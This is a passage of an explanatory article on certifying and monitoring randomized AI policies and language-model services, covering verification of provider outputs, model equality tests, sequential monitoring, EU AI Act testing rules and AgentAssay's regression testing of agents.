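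In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Averaging the gaps over 300 tokens revealed almost perfectly whether a provider had switched to a cheaper version of the model with less precise weights. Small changes were harder to detect when the provider and the verifier used different processors. For one model, a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 was hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

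The verifier needs the model's weights, the full input and the seed, so outsiders cannot check most commercial models this way. With that access, checking the text takes less computing time than generating it, because the model can process all the tokens at once. Zero-knowledge proofs could keep the weights secret, but they are far too slow for language models. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that would take about 18 days to prove a response of 2,000 tokens.

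Allowing small mismatches also lets a dishonest provider influence the response. If a response of 1,000 tokens contains 20 near-ties, and the provider can choose either token at each, it has about a million possible responses to choose from. It could pick one that leads to the decision it wants while keeping every gap small. A deterministic server prevents this, because the auditor can then require every token to match. The provider must still commit to the seed in advance, or it could try seeds until the model gives the answer it wants.

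## What a certificate covers and when it lapses

A certificate for a fixed program may only need to identify the program, its version and the tests it passed. For a randomized policy, the certified claim also depends on how the software draws its actions, how the environment affects those actions and what the opponent knows. If the certificate leaves one of these out, nobody can tell whether a later change affects the claim.

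### A certificate for the guard

In the earlier example, the guard's corridor is blocked on about one crossing in twenty. Each night the software tells the guard to cross to the other door with probability 10/19 (about 0.526) and otherwise to stay. The owner requires the guard to stop each attempt with at least 45% probability.

The tester reads the crossing probability, 0.526, from the software and measures the corridor separately. The corridor is blocked in 50 of 1,000 trial crossings, so the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the blocking rate runs from 3.7% to 6.5%. If the rate is 6.5%, the guard reaches the other door with probability 0.526 × 0.935, or about 49.2%. If it is 3.7%, the guard remains at the same door with probability 49.3%. The guard therefore stops at least 49% of attempts, whichever door the intruder picks.

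| Item | What the certificate states | A change that voids it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy version | Version 3.2, which crosses with probability 10/19 | An update lowers this probability to 0.4. An intruder who tries the other door now meets the guard only 38% of the time. |
| Sampling settings | The software makes a random draw every night. | Someone sets the software to take the likeliest action. The guard always tries to cross, so an intruder who tries last night's door meets the guard 5% of the time. |
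| Source of randomness | A secure generator with a secret seed | An intruder who learns the seed meets the guard less than 3% of the time. |
| Environment | Two doors, with the corridor blocked on 3.7% to 6.5% of attempts | Building work blocks the corridor on 20% of attempts. The guard reaches the other door only 42% of the time. |
| Opponent class | One intruder, who tries one door a night, knows the policy and all past positions, and cannot enter the corridor | The intruder finds a way to block the corridor, then tries the other door and never meets the guard. |
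| Verdict rule | A crossing succeeds if it takes at most two minutes. | The owner learns that an intruder needs only one minute, and a fifth of the successful crossings took longer. The figure for the other door falls to 40%. |
| Specification | The guard stops each attempt with a probability of at least 45%. | The owner now wants ten nights without a break-in. If the intruder tries every night, the chance is about 0.1%. |
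| Method | Calculation from the policy's probabilities and 1,000 crossings, a number fixed in advance | The tester admits to stopping when the results looked good, so the interval is invalid. |
| Bound and confidence level | At least 49%, with 95% confidence | The records show only 100 real crossings, 5 of them blocked. The bound falls to 46%. |
| Expiry | After 12 months, after any change to the items above, or when a monitor raises an alarm | The date passes and nobody has measured the corridor again. |

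Some of these changes make the claim false, while others only remove the evidence for it. With 100 crossings, for example, the guard still meets the 45% requirement, but the certificate overstates the bound. The confidence level covers only the measurement of the corridor, not the chance that the tester misread the software or the seed leaked.

A margin between the bound and the requirement makes a certificate last longer. The guard would still meet the 45% requirement if the corridor were blocked on up to 14.5% of attempts, so the certificate could remain valid through small changes in the corridor. Listing the items separately also makes renewal less work. If only the corridor changes, the tester repeats the crossings, and if only the crossing probability changes, the tester repeats the calculation.

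### What regulators require

The EU AI Act's risk management rules (European Commission, *Article 9*, as amended up to July 27, 2026) require providers to test high-risk AI systems before selling them or putting them into service. The tests must use "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose, so a requirement can be a probability, which the provider must set before testing.

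The article doesn't specify a numerical threshold, a confidence level or a number of runs. A provider that sets a 5% limit on failures can't tell from it whether 10 clean runs are enough or whether 59 are needed. Developers of AI agents have little other guidance. Huo and colleagues report that there is no widely accepted standard for deciding when an agent's tests are adequate.

Testing must also ensure that high-risk systems "perform consistently for their intended purpose". The article doesn't define this phrase. A more sensible reading is that the probabilities should stay within their stated limits, because requiring identical output every time would rule out randomized policies.

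Article 9 requires the provider to review the risks throughout the system's life, using data collected after release, so one test before release is not enough. The provider must also consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, for some systems and August 2, 2028, for others.

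The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons requires testing to show that the weapons work as intended against adaptive adversaries, but it sets no numerical failure rate. The gambling rules in the previous section are more specific, since one sets a 99% confidence level for tests of random number generators. A certificate for an autonomous weapon would have to describe the adversaries in the test as carefully as it describes the weapon.

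### Monitoring the guard's corridor

Someone has to notice when a certificate's conditions no longer hold. Repeating an ordinary test to check them causes too many false alarms. If each test has a 5% risk of a false alarm, testing every month on new data gives a 46% chance of at least one in a year.

A running likelihood ratio avoids this problem. For the guard's corridor, the tester compares a harmful blocking rate, 20%, with the top of the certified range, 6.5%. The ratio starts at 1. Each blocked attempt multiplies it by 0.20/0.065, or about 3.08, and each successful crossing multiplies it by 0.80/0.935, or about 0.856. The tester raises an alarm when the ratio reaches 20.

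Suppose the corridor is blocked on the 2nd, 5th, 9th and 11th attempts:

| Attempt | Blocked so far | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 2 | 5.9 |
| 9 | 3 | 11.4 |
| 10 | 3 | 9.8 |
| 11 | 4 | 30.1 |

The 11th attempt triggers the alarm. If the true blocking rate is 6.5% or lower, the ratio does not grow on average from one attempt to the next. It behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1, never gets a favorable bet, and so has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. The probability of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, no matter how long the monitoring lasts or how often the tester checks the ratio. Wald's test uses the same kind of ratio but also stops when the ratio is low enough to accept the policy.

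If the corridor is blocked on 20% of attempts from the start, the alarm comes after about 35 attempts on average. That is just over two months, because the guard tries to cross on about 53% of nights. The monitor is much slower if the corridor deteriorates later. After a year with a 5% blocking rate, the ratio is typically around one in 50 million, and it would take more than another year to reach 20.

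The usual solution, called Page's test or CUSUM, is to reset the ratio to 1 whenever it falls below 1. The test will eventually raise a false alarm even if nothing changes, so the tester chooses how often to accept one. With an alarm level of 1,000, false alarms come on average at least 1,000 attempts, or more than five years, apart. A rise in the blocking rate to 20% then takes roughly four months to detect. Lowering the alarm level would shorten that delay but cause more false alarms.

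This monitor cannot detect a leaked seed, because a leak would not make the corridor blocked more often. The owner would need a separate record of break-ins, which might miss a careful intruder. When the certified failure rate is too low to observe, it is better to monitor common events that the calculation depends on, such as blocked crossings.

### Checking whether a service has changed

A customer who uses a language model through a provider's servers usually can't inspect the policy version. The provider may have reduced the precision of the model's weights to save money, retrained the model or added a watermark that identifies its text. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) proposes comparing samples of the service's output with samples from a reference, which can be a trusted copy of the model or the same service at an earlier date.

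Their preferred test counts the positions at which two responses to the same prompt have the same token. It then calculates

D = (average matches within the reference sample) + (average matches within the service's sample) − 2 × (average matches between the samples).

Suppose two 50-token responses match in 12 positions on average when they come from the same sample, but in only 9 when they come from different samples. Then D = 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. If the two distributions were the same, D would be zero on average. To check whether 6 could be due to chance, the tester can pool the responses, then repeatedly split them at random into two groups and recalculate D. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a D of 6 or more, the tester concludes that the distributions differ.

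In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of 10 responses to each, the test had a median power (the probability of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against reduced precision and watermarks. Its power was much lower against the mildest reduction in precision, from 32 bits per weight to 16.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. They found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published, even though the researchers accepted either 32-bit or 16-bit precision as correct. One service differed from the published model about as much as a different model would. Each audit cost less than $1. Services from Together AI, which Liang co-founded, passed every test. The paper discloses his role and states that the company did not see the results before publication.

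A difference in output doesn't always mean worse performance. On a set of programming tasks, differences in D explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy gaps between services. An alarm therefore shows that the old evidence may no longer apply, and the customer still has to test whether the new version meets the specification.

The test can also miss a difference that matters to an opponent. Suppose two guards each pick a door at random on the first night. The first guard stays there on the second night, producing AA or BB, and the second guard switches, producing AB or BA. Two records match in one position on average, whether they come from the same guard or different guards, so D = 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. This test can't distinguish the guards with any number of samples, but an intruder who knows either guard's policy and sees the first night can predict the second. Gao, Liang and Guestrin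 acknowledge that counting matches cannot separate every pair of distributions. Other measures of similarity can, but they need more samples.

### What counts as a change

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the test's power stayed below 20% for smaller models with reduced precision, and that copies of the same model differed greatly on different software. It concluded that the test cannot be fully trusted. But *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) counts new software and hardware as changes worth detecting. The papers disagree partly about what the test is for. A customer checking whether the provider swapped the model would call a software difference a false alarm, but a certifier who tested a particular combination of model and software would want to know about it. The certificate should therefore list the software changes it allows.

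Another method needs token probabilities from a trusted copy of the model. Karvonen and colleagues describe a test that ranks one response from the service by probability among about 100 responses from the copy. If the service uses the same distribution as the copy, every rank is equally likely. Like the comparison of matching tokens, this tests the whole distribution but cannot verify a single response, because that requires a shared seed.

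Regular monitoring also has to be cheap. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) looks for prompts where two tokens are almost equally likely to come first in the response, because even a small change to the model can break the near-tie. To find them, its program sends short random prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one answer. It then samples each of the remaining prompts 50 times as a reference and checks them again later.

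In its simplest form, the test raises an alarm if any token appears in one sample but not the other. With two equally likely tokens and a large reference sample, the test raises a false alarm when all n new responses contain the same token, which happens with probability 2 × 0.5ⁿ. That is 25% for three responses and 0.2% for ten. In practice, Chauvin and colleagues used three responses to each of five prompts and averaged the differences in token frequencies.

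They compared this method with the Gao test on nine small models that they had altered in known ways. They scored each method by the probability that it would rate an altered model as more changed than an unaltered one, so guessing would score 0.5. With hourly checks costing $2.20 a year, their method scored 0.90 and the Gao test 0.61. Spending $67 a year raised the Gao test's score to 0.88.

Researchers monitored 53 commercial services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. Together AI's public log confirmed one of these changes, in which the company had replaced a Mistral model with a larger one. The other seven had no direct confirmation, so the true number of changes is uncertain.

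This method is better at detecting a new model than at checking a randomized policy. It examines one token at temperature zero, so it could miss a fault that affects only sampling at the temperature the customer uses. It also depends partly on the rounding differences that make servers unpredictable. A deterministic server would probably give the same answer every time, even to a prompt with a near-tie, but the customer could then compare the outputs directly.

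### Retesting after an update

When a developer announces an update, the certifier can test the new version before anyone uses it. Bhardwaj's program AgentAssay gives one of three verdicts, based on a confidence interval for the agent's success rate:

- **Pass:** the whole interval is at or above the required rate.
- **Fail:** the whole interval is below the required rate.
- **Inconclusive:** the interval includes the required rate, with part of it below.

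Suppose the required success rate is 85%. If 45 of 50 runs succeed, the interval is about 79% to 96%, which includes 85%, so the verdict is inconclusive. It is still inconclusive with 90 successes in 100 runs. With 180 in 200, the lower end of the interval is just above 85%, and the agent passes. A passing verdict allows automatic release, a failing one blocks it, and an inconclusive one refers the decision to a person.

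The verdict in this example depends on the choice of interval. AgentAssay uses the Wilson interval, which can fall short of its stated confidence level. The lower end of the Clopper-Pearson interval for 180 successes in 200 is just below 85%, so with that interval the verdict would still be inconclusive. A tester who plans to add runs after an inconclusive verdict should use AgentAssay's version of Wald's test, which allows for repeated checks.

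AgentAssay uses a second rule to compare an update with the old version. The update fails if its success rate is lower by a statistically significant amount and the observed fall is at least a chosen margin. Bhardwaj's formula gives 215 runs of each version as the number needed to detect a fall from 90% to 80% with 90% probability. But the formula ignores the margin. If the margin is 10 points and the true fall is exactly 10 points, the observed fall will be smaller than the margin about half the time, so the rule will catch the fall only about half the time, however many runs the tester makes. A tester who wants to detect a 10-point fall reliably therefore needs a smaller margin, such as 5 points.

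### Reusing saved runs

AgentAssay saves the steps of each run, along with its input, the agent's version and the time. Testers can reuse these records to check which tools the agent used or whether it broke a rule, without paying for new runs. For example, if the customer adds a rule that the agent must back up files before deleting them, a program can search the old runs for violations. One violation proves that the old version could break the rule, but finding none doesn't rule out rare failures.

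Saved runs of the old version can serve as the baseline for testing an update, which halves the number of new runs needed. They cannot replace runs of the new version, as Bhardwaj acknowledges. The old runs must cover the same kinds of task, under the same conditions, as the new ones. If the agent handled easy requests last month and difficult ones this month, a lower success rate doesn't show that the update made it worse.

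The report's experiments used five language models on shopping, customer support and programming tasks, with 7,605 runs that cost $227 in total. The sequential test needed 22 runs instead of a fixed 100, or 78% fewer. However, every model succeeded on every run in this comparison, so it did not show whether the test would catch a drop in the success rate. The test would also need more runs for a less reliable agent. Bhardwaj expects it to take about 52 runs for an example agent that succeeds 90% of the time.

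AgentAssay can also compare behavioral fingerprints, which summarize each run in 14 numbers, such as how often the agent used each tool, how long its answer was and how much the run cost. In the main table of results, fingerprints detected changes in behavior 86% of the time, while tests of the success rate detected none. The text and a chart give 79% for fingerprints, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The changes did not make the agents fail, so a fingerprint is more useful as a warning than as a reason to reject an update.

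AgentAssay's headline saving of 100% comes from a version that used only saved runs, so a developer can't get it when testing an update that has never run. Bhardwaj says tests with deliberately weakened agents are still in preparation, so AgentAssay's ability to catch real failures has not yet been proven.

An agent can deteriorate over many updates if each one is compared only with the one before, even if the comparisons are reliable. Suppose the comparison allows a drop of up to 5 percentage points, and each of ten updates lowers the success rate by 2 points. Every update may pass, but the rate falls from 90% to 70%. A certifier should therefore keep the saved runs of the version that earned the certificate and compare every update with those, as well as with the required rate.
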